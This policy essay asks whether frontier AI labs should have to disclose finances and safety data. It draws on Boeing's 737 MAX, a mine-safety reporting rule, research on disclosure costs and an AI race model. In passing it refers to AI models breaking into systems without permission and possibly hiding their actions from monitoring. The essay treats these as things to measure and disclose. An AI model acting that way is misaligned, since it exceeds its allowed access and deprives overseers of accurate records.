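Boeing was one of the most closely watched listed companies in the world when two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down.

A committee of the US House of Representatives later documented the pressure on the people who built the plane. Boeing was racing to catch up with a rival Airbus model, and managers had put a countdown clock in a conference room. In a 2016 internal survey of Boeing employees who helped certify its planes on the regulator's behalf, 39% of those who responded reported undue pressure. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million a plane if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX, so Boeing had a reason to play down anything new in the cockpit.

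Southwest's first order was for 150 planes, so the discount could have cost Boeing $150 million, about 0.2% of its revenue in 2011. An investor had little reason to care about that sum, but the discount might have been the most useful fact in the contract for a safety regulator, because it tied money to a specific safety decision.

Boeing's annual reports gave the planned production rate for the 737, which was due to rise from 47 planes a month to 57, so a reader might have wondered about the strain on the factory. But the reports didn't mention the survey or the clock, and the accounts looked excellent, with revenue reaching a record $101 billion in 2018. Like Anthropic in early 2026, Boeing had plenty of money but was still under competitive pressure.

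Materiality doesn't fully explain the omission. The crashes and the grounding that followed cost Boeing around $20 billion, so a fault that could ground the MAX was clearly important to investors. The people who wrote the annual report may not have known about the fault, and the form didn't require them to find out whether engineers felt rushed. Boeing is a single case that people study because its planes crashed, so it can't show how often annual reports leave out such pressure.

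The securities regulator eventually acted in September 2022, when Boeing agreed to pay $200 million and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, agreed to pay $1 million, without admitting or denying the findings. According to the SEC (2022), Boeing assured the public a month after the first crash that the MAX was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies", even though an internal review had already found that MCAS was a continuing safety problem and Boeing had begun to redesign it. After the second crash, Muilenburg said that nothing had been missed in certification, although he knew of information suggesting otherwise.

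According to the SEC's order, quoted in the NYU Securities Enforcement Empirical Database, Boeing made the misleading statements in November 2018 and April 2019. The SEC therefore penalised Boeing for what it told investors after people had died, not for its years of silence about schedule pressure. The law firm Cooley (2022) considered the settlement small compared with the $2.5 billion that Boeing had agreed to pay in a criminal case, but only $244 million of that was a criminal penalty, and most of the rest compensated airlines.

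### Labs inside larger companies

An AI lab inside a large group is even harder to see than a safety problem at Boeing, because the group's accounts may not show the lab's budget separately. Auditors often start by asking whether an item would change pre-tax profit by 5%, although the SEC warns them not to rely on that test alone. For Alphabet in 2024, 5% was about $6 billion, so Google DeepMind could lose $5 billion by delaying a model and stay below that level. By comparison, Anthropic's operating profit in its best quarter so far was about $1 billion.

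American accounting rules let a company divide its results the way its top executives review them. Meta reports separate results for its virtual-reality division, which lost $17.7 billion in 2024, but not for its AI lab. Extending public-company reporting to private labs wouldn't change what Meta and Alphabet disclose, since they already follow those rules.

Companies' written warnings to investors give little space to the risks AI poses to society. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2025) examines the AI risk statements of 50 American companies for 2024, including ten large technology companies such as Alphabet and Meta. The technology companies averaged 17 sentences on legal risks from AI and 11 on competition, but only eight on risks to society. They tended to blame those risks on others, such as customers who misuse a model. None of the 50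 companies mentioned dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to help build a weapon.

Those filings predate the break-ins of 2026, and companies may be more candid in later ones. But by Ortutay's count, SpaceX's 2026 prospectus had only 38 pages of risk factors for its rockets, satellites and AI combined, less than half as many as Anthropic's.

### How specific are the warnings?

Companies increasingly mention AI risk but explain little about it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues searched more than 30,000 American annual reports and found that the share of companies mentioning AI as a risk rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. Discussion of AI risk averaged only 2.7 sentences per company. About a quarter of all companies listed AI as a risk without mentioning AI in the description of their business, which suggests that many were copying a fashionable warning.

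*The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026), a British study, tried to measure how much such warnings reveal by using a language model to sort 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 listed companies. The last column of the table covers the 643 reports from 2025 that mentioned AI risk.

| Level | Example | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate | AI is changing quickly and may affect our business | 11% |
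| Moderate | AI regulation may affect our legal obligations | 79% |
| Substantive | We have set aside £5 million to bring three high-risk systems into line with the EU's AI Act by a set date | 10% |

Only 4.3% of the reports from 2025 contained substantive warnings. Most of the others named a kind of risk but didn't explain how the harm would happen or what the company was doing about it.

The 4.3% figure probably understates the number of reports that contain useful information. Jaworski and Sutton gave each report the rating that most of its passages received, so one detailed paragraph among five vague ones didn't change the rating. They also checked the model's ratings against only one person's labels, and they describe the ratings as approximate. Most of the companies use AI rather than develop it, so they have less to report about some risks. A bank, for example, has less to explain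 about losing control of a model than OpenAI does.

Only four of the 9,821 reports described an incident that AI had caused. Jaworski and Sutton reasonably conclude that companies report incidents elsewhere, if at all. Regulators shouldn't expect to find the past year's incidents in an annual report unless a rule specifically requires companies to include them.

### Mine owners had to publish their safety records

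Congress has written such a rule for mines. After an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010, Senator Jay Rockefeller added a section on mine safety to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mostly about banks. Companies that own American mines and file reports with the SEC must now list their serious safety citations, proposed fines, legal actions and deaths in their annual and quarterly reports. If inspectors find an imminent danger, the company must file a current report within four business days. The rule has no materiality threshold, so a conglomerate has to report on even its smallest mine.

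None of these facts were new. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), which inspects mines, had put them on its website since 2000, usually within a day of an inspection. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, could therefore study what happened when companies repeated public information in a financial report. They compared mines whose owners file with the SEC with mines whose owners don't:

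effect of the rule = (after − before, for mines in SEC reports) − (after − before, for other mines)

Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected all mines equally, such as better equipment. The working paper *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (2016) estimates the size of the effects using data from 2002 to 2013.

| Outcome | Effect of the rule |
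|---|---|
| Safety citations per hour of inspection | 11% fewer |
| Injuries that killed, permanently disabled or kept someone off work for at least a week | 13% fewer |
| Coal mined per hour of work | 7.1% less |

Mines in SEC reports had averaged about 1.45 of these injuries a year per 100 full-time workers, so a 13% fall means roughly one fewer injury a year per 530 workers. Christensen and colleagues assumed that wages make up about 12.5% of a coal mine's revenue, so producing 7.1% less per hour has a modest cost, about 0.9% of revenue.

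Minor citations, which companies don't have to report, fell along with serious ones. This suggests that inspectors weren't going easier on companies that had to publish their citations, since they would probably have done so by downgrading serious citations to minor ones. The two groups of mines had also followed similar trends before 2010 and responded alike to a safety law that Congress passed after an earlier disaster. Public anger over Upper Big Branch may have hit listed companies harder than others, but these findings are fairly strong evidence that the rule itself made mines safer.

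One reason the new reports made a difference, even though they repeated public information, is that they put all of a parent company's violations in one place under its own name. The MSHA website listed mines individually, often under the name of a subsidiary. Berkshire Hathaway, for instance, owned several through an energy company's stake in another company. Senior executives also had to certify the documents that contained the violations, and SEC filings reached journalists and fund managers who would never have searched a mining database.

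Investors reacted when companies filed current reports about imminent danger orders. Share prices fell by an average of 0.4% relative to the market over two days, and mutual funds sold some of their shares. Before the rule, when such orders appeared only on the MSHA website, share prices hardly moved. The price changes are only weakly statistically significant, and Christensen and colleagues couldn't determine how much of the improvement came from investors and how much from embarrassed managers.

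Where the figures appear therefore seems to matter. A suggestion listed on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles, would move the mine data from quarterly reports into a separate filing. That would tidy up the reports, but fewer people might see the data.

### Does listing itself make workplaces safer?

The mining rule added safety figures to reports that companies were already filing with the SEC. Extending SEC reporting to private labs would also bring the other effects of public ownership, and studies disagree about whether those effects are good for safety.

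Gilje and Wittry (2021), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, followed American coal mines that became part of a listed company. Violations linked to rare accidents rose by nearly 57%, and deaths rose sharply. The mines also produced 13.2% more coal per hour, which earned the average mine about $3.2 million more a year. Liang, Qi and colleagues (2022), in *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?*, studied a wider range of industries and found lower injury rates at listed firms. The raw averages in their online appendix are 8.4 injuries per 100 workers at listed firms and 9.1 at private ones.

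Both results could be right. Gilje and Wittry found an increase only in the risk of unlikely events that can kill, not in the most common kinds of risk, while Liang and colleagues counted all recorded injuries, most of which are minor. A listed company might prevent more sprains but run a greater risk of an explosion, which would be a bad trade for an AI lab. The coal result is less secure than it looks, though, because buyers may choose mines that they already plan to run harder.

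The studies' findings are consistent on the value of outside scrutiny. When inspectors' offices moved further away, violations rose at listed coal mines but not at private ones. When local newspapers closed, injuries rose more at listed firms. In an interview for Georgetown McDonough's *Office Hours*, Liang said that journalists and regulators can't watch every company, so they concentrate on the visible ones. OpenAI is already highly visible, so listing would probably add less scrutiny there than at an obscure manufacturer, but it would still bring the full pressure of quarterly earnings.

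Gilje and Wittry also found that the effect occurred only in years when coal prices were falling. In such years, managers of listed companies have to convince distant shareholders that weak results aren't their fault. A listed lab may therefore need closer watching when its growth slows, even if it still has plenty of cash.

### Reports for everyone else

If investors are the wrong audience, disclosure could be written for a different one. The legal scholar Ann Lipton makes the general case for this in *Not Everything Is About Investors*. Securities filings are the only broad account that American companies must give of themselves, and employees, competitors, local communities and regulators have long relied on them. Reformers in the early 20th century and again in the 1970s wanted companies to report to the public directly. Each time, lawmakers settled for reports to investors and expected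 investors to stand in for everyone else. Lipton argues that this arrangement no longer works, because huge companies can stay private and investors use their better information to push managers to pursue profit in ways that harm other people.

Lipton (2022), in *Corporate Reporting*, proposed that all large companies, whether or not they sell shares to the public, should report on their finances, governance, environmental impact, working conditions, political activity and treatment of customers, including customer safety. Lipton would measure size by assets, employees and revenue, and OpenAI would qualify on revenue alone. Lipton wanted the United States to follow the European Union, but the EU has since exempted most of the companies its rules were meant to cover.

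Her plan relies on people outside the company to punish bad behaviour, for example by shopping or working elsewhere. This works better for a company that underpays its staff than for AI catastrophes, whose victims may have no connection to the lab and so no way to boycott it in advance. "Customer safety" is also too narrow a heading for a model that could harm people who aren't customers, so an AI version would need to cover the public explicitly.

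Chakravorti applied a similar idea to Anthropic, which as a Delaware public benefit corporation must already report periodically on how it has served the people it affects. His "Public Risk Statement" would describe costs to workers, customers and bystanders. It would also have to state who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it. He and Oxfam keep a register of 103 AI risks, which includes people wrongly flagged by a Dutch fraud algorithm and doctors in Poland whose skills declined as they relied on AI. He noted that Anthropic's prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills.

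Those are good questions for a safety regulator too. But many of the harms in Chakravorti's register have little to do with Anthropic's models, and a register of past harm is a poor guide to a disaster that hasn't happened. He also argues that the statement would help future investors, because they may eventually bear costs that now fall on outsiders. That argument may persuade a company to publish the statement, but Lipton warns that describing social harms as threats to profit can distort what companies disclose.

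The SEC is unlikely to create such a report on its own. In May 2026 it proposed scrapping its climate-disclosure rule, saying that disclosure duties should follow materiality and avoid "the practical effect of dictating corporate behavior" (SEC, 2026). *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Risk Disclosure Rule* (Dewey, 2026) explains that the agency now reads its legal authority as covering only disclosures comparable to those Congress listed in the 1930s. An AI safety table would therefore probably need an act of Congress, as the mining rule did.

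### What would an AI safety table contain?

The mining rule covered facts that can be counted, such as citations and deaths. Proposals for AI are generally broader. Strauss and O'Reilly would make companies report major model failures, outages and changes to safety guardrails. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, suggest standard disclosures on subjects including how a lab divides its computing power, how it intends its models to behave and how it tests them against attack. A disclosure table closer to the mining rule might have six rows.

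| Subject | What the lab would report | How someone could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins | Each time a model entered a system without permission | Computer logs and the owners of those systems |
| Release tests | Tests that the lab's policy required, tests it finished and how long they took | Dated test records |
| Danger thresholds | Thresholds each model reached and the promised protections in place at release | Outside testers repeat some of the tests |
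| Commitments | Every safety requirement the lab removed or loosened | Anyone compares the old and new policies |
| Known faults | Number of serious faults still open 90 days after outsiders reported them | The outsiders' own records |
| Staff pressure | Share of safety staff who reported undue pressure | An outside firm runs an anonymous survey |

The last row comes from Boeing, whose survey might have alarmed a regulator two years before the first crash. The fourth row would have recorded the end of Anthropic's promise to pause. That change became public anyway, as mine citations did, but listing it beside the changes at other labs would make it harder to overlook.

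A lab's disclosures would be much harder to verify than a mine operator's. MSHA must inspect underground mines at least four times a year, and its inspectors write the citations that companies publish. No equivalent body inspects AI labs, so a lab would mostly be reporting on itself. California collects reports of serious incidents from large developers, but the law exempts those reports from public-records requests.

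A financial auditor could confirm that the number of break-ins in the table matched the lab's logs. The auditor couldn't tell from the logs how many break-ins the lab had missed, and a lab with poor monitoring would look safer than a careful one. One solution would be to stage some incidents and see how many the lab catches:

estimated incidents = reported incidents ÷ share of staged incidents that the lab caught

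If an auditor secretly staged 50 break-ins and the lab noticed 30, its detection rate would be 60%. A lab that reported 12 real break-ins would then probably have had about 20. The estimate would be too low if real break-ins were harder to spot than staged ones, which is likely if a model tries to hide its actions. But this method would stop a lab from improving its record by not looking for break-ins.

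Some of the supporting evidence would have to stay private, since a full description of an unfixed fault could help criminals exploit it. Tomei and colleagues suggest audits as a compromise, with an outsider examining the secret material and publishing only a conclusion. The six rows could mostly contain counts and dates, with the details going to a regulator.

Until OpenAI lists its shares, the table couldn't influence the company through a share price. Business customers and prospective investors could still read the table, and executives would have to sign it. Mine managers had always been able to look up their own citations, but many may have paid closer attention once they had to sign the list.

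## What would mandatory disclosure cost?

A frontier lab that had to publish its accounts would pay more for auditors and lawyers. Its rivals, suppliers and customers could also read figures it would rather keep private, and the pressure of reporting might make it less safe. Economists have fairly good estimates of the spending on auditors and lawyers, which is the smallest of these burdens for a company worth a trillion dollars. They have only rough estimates of the harm that rivals can do, and very little evidence about the effect on safety.

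### Auditors, lawyers and internal controls

Companies have a reason to exaggerate what a rule costs, since a high figure may persuade the regulator to drop it. Before the SEC shortened its filing deadlines in 2002, 46 companies of about the same size estimated the cost at between $12,500 and $5 million. In *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022) treat that survey as a warning against relying on companies' own estimates, and instead estimate the cost from what companies do to avoid the rules.

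Some rules for listed companies apply only above a certain public float, which is the market value of the shares that outsiders hold. Companies bunch just below the threshold only in years when the rule is in force, which suggests that complying has a cost. They shrink their float mainly by paying cash to shareholders and borrowing to replace it. Companies just below a threshold are also more likely to release bad news in the quarter that determines their float.

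Too much debt is also expensive, and a company needs more of it the further it has to shrink. A company with a float of $80 million can get under a $75 million threshold cheaply, while one with $300 million is better off obeying the rule. At some size in between, the two costs are equal. Ewens and colleagues estimated that size from the amount of bunching, then used earlier research on the cost of excess debt to estimate what a company of that size would pay to stay below the threshold, which is also what the rule would cost it. This is a net cost, because companies will cross the threshold if the benefits, such as access to new capital, outweigh the cost of the rules, as Columbia Business School notes in its account of the research.

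| Threshold | What companies below it avoid | Float at which avoidance stops paying | Net cost of the rules per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million | Fuller disclosure | $27 million | $26,000 |
| $75 million | Reports on internal controls (a company's checks on its own accounts) and earlier deadlines | $95 million | $122,000 |
| $700 million, for newly listed companies | A package of disclosure and control rules | $838 million | $713,000 |

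These costs grow much more slowly than companies do, because a large part of them is fixed. For the package in the last row, Ewens and colleagues estimated that a float 1% larger raises the cost by about 0.42%:

yearly cost = $713,000 × (float ÷ $838 million)^0.423

A company ten times as large therefore pays only about 2.6 times as much. The next table applies the formula to companies of very different sizes. The last column shows the total cost over all future years, discounted at 7%, relative to the float.

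| Public float | Cost per year | All future costs as a share of float |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $216,000 | 6.2% |
| $102 million (the median US listed company) | $293,000 | 4.1% |
| $838 million | $713,000 | 1.2% |
| $1 trillion | $14 million | 0.02% |

The version that Ewens and colleagues published in 2024 raises the figure for the median company to 4.3%, with a range of 2.1% to 6.3% depending on how they extrapolate. The figure for a trillion-dollar company is much less certain because it applies the formula to a company more than 1,000 times as large as any whose cost they estimated directly. But even if the true cost were ten times higher, it would be little more than the cash OpenAI expects to use in an average day in 2026.

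Quarterly reports on their own are cheap too. The National Law Review gives the SEC's estimate that three quarterly reports cost an average company about $330,000 a year, while one half-yearly report would cost $132,000. OpenAI uses $330,000 of cash roughly every four minutes. It already has audited accounts, so its extra costs would be lower than those of a company without them.

For a start-up worth $50 million, $216,000 a year might pay for one of its few engineers. A disclosure law for AI developers would therefore need a size threshold, and some developers would try to stay below it. A lab worth hundreds of billions of dollars could hardly shrink enough to fall below it, but a threshold based on revenue would miss a lab that had raised billions and not yet sold anything.

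Compliance costs probably don't explain why large companies stay private. Ewens and colleagues calculated that removing all the costs they measured would have raised a venture-backed company's yearly chance of listing from 0.95% to 1.4%. This difference accounts for only 7.4% of the fall in listings since 2000.

The method can't measure the cost of rules that apply to every listed company regardless of size. The formula is also a poor guide to the value of a frontier lab's trade secrets. A small company that stays below a threshold may be protecting its secrets as well as saving on fees, so the estimates for small companies include some of both costs. But the formula's growth rate comes from audit fees and spending on internal controls, and there is no reason the value of a lab's secrets should grow at the same rate as its audit bill.

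### What rivals could do with the figures

Economists use "proprietary cost" to mean the harm a company suffers when others use what it discloses. Most German private companies behaved as though this cost was high, and didn't publish the accounts they were legally required to until the government began to enforce the law properly in 2007. Bernard (2016), in *Is the risk of product market predation a cost of disclosure?*, found that companies short of money were more likely than others to keep their accounts secret before then. He argues that they feared predation, in which a competitor cuts its prices or spends heavily on things such as advertising to drive a rival out of the market.

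If disclosure let rivals see how long a lab's cash would last, a richer one could use that information to try to drive the lab out of business with low prices. Suppose a lab has $12 billion and spends $1 billion a month, so it can last a year. A richer rival cuts its prices, and matching them costs the lab another $1 billion a month. The lab can now last only six months. A rival that has seen the lab's accounts knows how long it must keep its own prices low, whereas one that had to guess might not risk trying. The price war would put the lab under financial strain and competitive pressure at once, when one would most expect it to shorten its safety tests.

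Bernard's evidence shows that struggling companies hid their accounts, but it doesn't show that rivals would have attacked them. The companies may have been hiding from their banks, or from suppliers who would have asked for payment in advance. Shroff (2016), in *Discussion of ‘Is the Risk of Product Market Predation’*, considers what the findings mean for disclosure rules, especially those for small private companies, few of which resemble OpenAI. Leaks have already given OpenAI's rivals a fair idea of its cash burn. Disclosure would be more dangerous for a smaller lab with a few months of cash and no press coverage of its finances.

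A broader study, *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation* (Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke, 2019), suggests that disclosure rules can discourage companies from developing new products. European countries require limited-liability companies to publish accounts, but each country sets its own size limit below which private companies can omit most of the detail. The study used these differences to compare industries in up to 26 countries between 2000 and 2018. For each industry, it applied each country's limits to the typical spread of company sizes across Europe and calculated what share of companies would have to report. This kept real differences in company size between countries, which might have other causes, from distorting the comparison.

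In industries where the rules would cover another 10% of companies, the share of companies that innovated was about 5% lower. The average company also spent less on innovation, but the industry's total spending did not fall, because a few mostly larger companies spent more. Companies that had to report innovated less, while their competitors, customers and suppliers innovated more, presumably because they learned something useful from the accounts. When Germany began enforcing its rules, total innovation spending in local markets did fall, mainly in niche markets with only one or two companies, where nobody nearby could benefit from their information.

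A frontier lab has little in common with the companies that lost the most. A small manufacturer with a profitable niche can keep competitors away by keeping its profits quiet, but OpenAI's competitors already know that AI is a large market. The European limits also affected only smaller companies, since the largest had to report everywhere. A law limited to frontier labs would put the burden on the largest companies and give smaller developers free information. It might therefore spread innovation across more companies, though Breuer and colleagues couldn't tell whether the shift towards large companies came from the way Europe wrote its rules or from something about small companies in general.

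The cost to a lab depends on which figures it publishes.

| Figures | Who could use them against the lab | What listed companies must publish |
|---|---|---|
| Compute contracts | Suppliers that can see how badly it needs capacity | Large commitments and major contracts, with some terms blacked out |
| Margins | Customers who want discounts, and rivals deciding where to cut prices | Profit for the whole company and for any division it reports separately |
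| Customer lists | Rivals' sales staff | The revenue share of any customer above 10%, which the accounts need not name |

Compute contracts are probably the most sensitive of these. Anthropic rented $5.0 billion of computing at short notice in the third quarter. If its suppliers had learned from its filings how urgently it needed the capacity and charged 5% more, it would have paid an extra $250 million, about 17 times the estimated yearly cost of compliance for a company worth a trillion dollars. Revealing margins could be just as expensive, since a 1% discount for every customer would cost Anthropic nearly $700 million a year at its third-quarter rate of sales. Both examples assume that suppliers and customers would learn something new from the filings, but large ones often know a good deal already. Customer lists hardly matter, because the rules for listed companies don't require them.

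Disclosure also hurts a lab's competitive position less if its rivals have to disclose too. Anthropic must now publish figures that OpenAI can read, but has to rely on the press for OpenAI's figures. A law covering both labs would remove OpenAI's advantage, which is one reason to expect OpenAI to oppose it and Anthropic to mind it less.

When OpenAI announced its confidential filing in June 2026, it said there were "things we want to do that are likely easier as a private company", and called the choice "a complicated set of tradeoffs". It did not say what those things were, according to ABC News. They might include spending heavily for years without having to explain each quarter's loss, or signing compute contracts that rivals can't study. The remark was about becoming a listed company, which also brings outside shareholders and a daily share price, so it doesn't show how much OpenAI would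 object to disclosure alone. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said public markets are "much bigger than the private markets" and so a better place to raise money for computing. A law that made OpenAI publish its accounts while it stayed private would expose it to scrutiny without giving it access to those markets.

### Can reporting make a lab less safe?

Mandatory disclosure could add to the pressure on safety. Published results invite earnings forecasts, and factories that just met their forecasts had more injuries. Research on investment also suggests that companies may cut spending that pays off slowly when they have to report more often, and safety research pays off slowly if it earns the lab anything at all.

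The SEC required yearly reports from 1934, half-yearly ones from 1955 and quarterly ones from 1970, but some stock exchanges demanded frequent reports earlier, so companies had to start reporting more often at different times. Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam (2017), in *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia*, compared companies that had just started reporting more often with similar companies that hadn't. Yearly investment in fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery, fell by 1.5% to 1.9% of total assets and stayed lower for at least five years. These companies normally invested about 9% of their assets a year, so the fall was roughly a fifth.

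Kraft and colleagues conclude that much of this decline in investment came from managers thinking too much about the near future. The companies became less productive and grew more slowly after the cut, whereas cutting wasteful spending should have made them more productive. The decline was also concentrated in industries where investments take longer to pay off, and short-term assets such as inventory didn't fall similarly.

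In theory, this can happen even when everyone acts rationally. A manager who spends money on a long project reports lower profits now, and investors can't tell whether it was well spent or wasted. A manager who cares about this year's share price is therefore tempted to spend less. Investors expect this and allow for it, so nobody gains, but any manager who was the only one to stop would look worse than the rest.

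Safety research fits this theory well. Investors can't separate it from other research in a lab's accounts, and they can't see the accidents it prevents. But Kraft and colleagues studied only fixed assets, because problems with the data ruled out research spending, and the companies they studied operated more than half a century ago. Frontier labs show little sign of underinvesting overall. Anthropic signed many of its computing commitments, which total $900.9 billion, while it was preparing to list. If quarterly reports do make a lab cut something, it may well choose spending that doesn't bring in customers.

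Later evidence from Britain suggests otherwise. From 2007, European rules required listed companies to issue short statements between their half-yearly reports. Kraft and colleagues cite research finding that these statements did not reduce investment by British companies. The comparison is weak because 94% of the companies newly covered by the rule gave only written descriptions, without quarterly sales or profit figures. A lab that published brief updates without such figures might therefore escape some of the pressure that full quarterly accounts create, but a regulator would also learn less.

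Americans are now debating the same question. Under the SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) proposal, a listed company could replace its quarterly reports with one half-yearly report. FCLTGlobal, a non-profit that promotes long-term investment, supports the idea as a way to reduce short-term thinking. CCMR (2026), a research committee on capital markets, reviewed the evidence and found the benefits unclear, since short-term thinking has many causes that a change in reporting might not affect. *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026) reports that a group of professors think the proposal exaggerates the benefits and plays down the harm. *Comment Letter on the SEC's Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026), by a group of accounting researchers, broadly supports making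 the change optional.

In a CFA Institute survey of investors, 85% thought that managers' pay and incentives affected long-term decisions much more than an extra 90 days between reports would. Investors aren't neutral, since they use quarterly reports but don't have to prepare them, but their answer is plausible for AI labs. Anthropic's founders, for instance, have large stakes in the company and little reason to fear losing their jobs over a bad quarter. A private lab that had to publish quarterly accounts would face less pressure than a listed one because it has no daily share price, though it would still face some if it was about to raise money.

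### When rivals know how close the race is

Published information could also affect safety by changing what labs know about each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI and finds that better-informed teams can take more risk.

Each team in the model has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is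 as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that is best for itself, given what the others are doing.

The result depends on what the teams know. If they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, they all choose the same level of safety:

s = μ ÷ (e × number of teams), up to a maximum of 1

If each team knows only its own capability, the weak ones take risks to make up for it. If all capabilities are public, the leader can be as careful as its lead over the second team allows:

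s = lead ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which gives a 70% chance of disaster. A leader that is at least 1 ahead can choose complete safety. The table shows the average chance of disaster for three sets of assumptions.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Nobody knows anything | Each team knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
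|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, complete ignorance is never worse than the alternatives, but no disclosure policy could bring it about because labs test their own AI systems. The realistic choice is whether labs know only about themselves or also about each other. Sharing information makes two bitter rivals more dangerous and two milder ones safer, but it makes almost no difference with five bitter rivals. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust each other and reach agreements.

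The model is a poor match for the present race in other ways. It has a single winner and a single moment of danger, whereas labs release new models every few months and customers buy from several of them. Nobody in the model checks a team's safety or punishes it for taking risks. The teams' only reason to be careful is to lower the chance of disaster, while a real lab can also lose customers over an unsafe product.

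In the model, teams learn how capable their rivals are, and most financial figures, such as a rival's cash balance or debts, reveal little about that. Other parts of a prospectus reveal more. Spending on research computing hints at how large a lab's next AI model will be, and commitments to buy more computing hint at the size of later ones. Anthropic's warning to investors that it was close to a safety threshold was plainly information about capability. Rivals can already test any AI model that a lab releases, so a filing is most useful to them when it reveals something about models that are still secret.

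Such a disclosure could make labs more careful or less. In its current policy, Anthropic promises to delay an inadequately protected model if the company has a clear lead, and published figures could show that it has one. If they instead showed that OpenAI was close behind, the policy would let Anthropic continue. This resembles the model's result for public information, in which the leader's caution depends on the size of its lead. A regulator worried about races should therefore be more cautious about publishing research computing and internal progress than about runway or debt.

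### Cheaper money and earlier exposure of fraud

Publishing accounts also benefits companies financially, because investors charge less for their money when they know more about where it is going. Kraft and colleagues cite evidence that more frequent reports reduce the cost of capital. If a lab borrowed $40 billion and public accounts lowered its interest rate by half a percentage point, it would save $200 million a year, about 14 times the estimated yearly cost of compliance. OpenAI plans to borrow, so it could benefit.

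The saving may be smaller, because a fund that invests billions of dollars in OpenAI can ask to see its accounts first. Breuer and colleagues found that European disclosure rules made it somewhat easier for companies to get finance, but not by enough to make up for the discouraging effect on innovation. Most of those companies were private and couldn't sell shares to the public. OpenAI would be in the same position if a law made it publish its accounts before it went public.

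Supporters of disclosure as a protection against fraud include NASAA, which represents state securities regulators. NASAA (2026) opposes the SEC's proposal for half-yearly reporting partly because it expects less frequent reports to make fraud easier and capital more expensive. Its members deal with small investors who have lost their savings, so it gives the risk of fraud a lot of weight.

Private companies can hide a great deal. The SEC alleged in 2018 that Theranos, a private blood-testing company, had told investors to expect more than $100 million of revenue in 2014 but made little more than $100,000. It could hardly have hidden that gap if it had published audited accounts every year. But Enron and the German payments company Wirecard were both listed, and they misled their auditors and investors for years. Public accounts give more people a chance to spot a fraud, including journalists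 and investors who profit when a share price falls, but finding it may still take a long time.

Fraud would matter for safety because a lab that reported cash or sales it didn't have could run out of money without warning. A regulator who thought the lab had 18 months of runway would have no reason to watch its next launch especially closely. But there is no evidence that any frontier lab has done this, and financial fraud is rare among companies with reputable auditors, so preventing it should not count as a large part of the benefit of disclosure.

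### What confidentiality would save

A lab that sent its figures only to a regulator would spend about as much on auditors and internal controls as one that published them. The regulator would need reliable accounts just as investors do, and might ask for more detail. The lab would save some legal work, because it wouldn't have to write for readers who might sue.

Disclosing confidentially to regulators would remove most of the proprietary cost, since suppliers, customers and rivals couldn't read the figures. Companies already give governments sensitive information in confidence. For example, the innovation data that Breuer and colleagues used came from confidential company surveys by national statistical offices and research centres. But a leak could bring the whole cost back at once. Journalists described Anthropic's prospectus about a month before it was public. A lab might also worry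 about other parts of the government seeing its accounts, because the government is a customer and, in Anthropic's case, has been an opponent in court.

Confidential reports would also avoid most of the harm to safety. Without published results, analysts would have little basis for quarterly forecasts, and rivals would learn nothing about how close the race was. A lab might still cut long-term work to please the regulator if it expected trouble after every bad quarter, but the regulator can ask how the lab spent the money before treating a loss as a bad sign.

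Keeping the disclosures confidential would avoid the drawbacks of publication but lose its benefits. Small lenders and investors would have no new reason to charge a lab less for capital, and nobody outside the regulator could catch a false figure. Managers would also be spared the public embarrassment that seems to have improved safety at American mines.

How much a lab would save through confidentiality also depends on whether it is listed. Anthropic has to publish its accounts anyway, so confidentiality could protect only information that goes beyond them, such as its internal plans or the full text of its compute contracts. OpenAI would save much more at first, but if it lists in the first half of 2027, most of that saving will last only a few months.

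## Who should receive the figures, and what could they do with them?

Confidential reports keep a lab's figures from its rivals, but they improve safety only if their readers can act on them. Proposals for AI labs differ mainly in who the reader would be. Large private companies could publish accounts, as listed companies do. They could also report figures confidentially to a regulator (supervisory reporting), or hire an outside auditor to check their internal controls, the routines a company uses to catch its mistakes.

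| | Public reports | Supervisory reports | Outside auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Securities law, with new thresholds | A new duty, or existing powers to demand information | A voluntary promise, unless a law requires it |
| Recipient | Everyone | One regulator | The lab's board |
| Content | Audited accounts, major contracts, risk factors | Whatever the regulator asks for, including forecasts and full contracts | An opinion on whether the controls work |
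| Trigger | Size | Size, or an event such as a missed payment | A date in the calendar |
| Response when figures worsen | Investors sell shares or charge more for loans | Questions, then inspection | The board tells managers to fix the problem |
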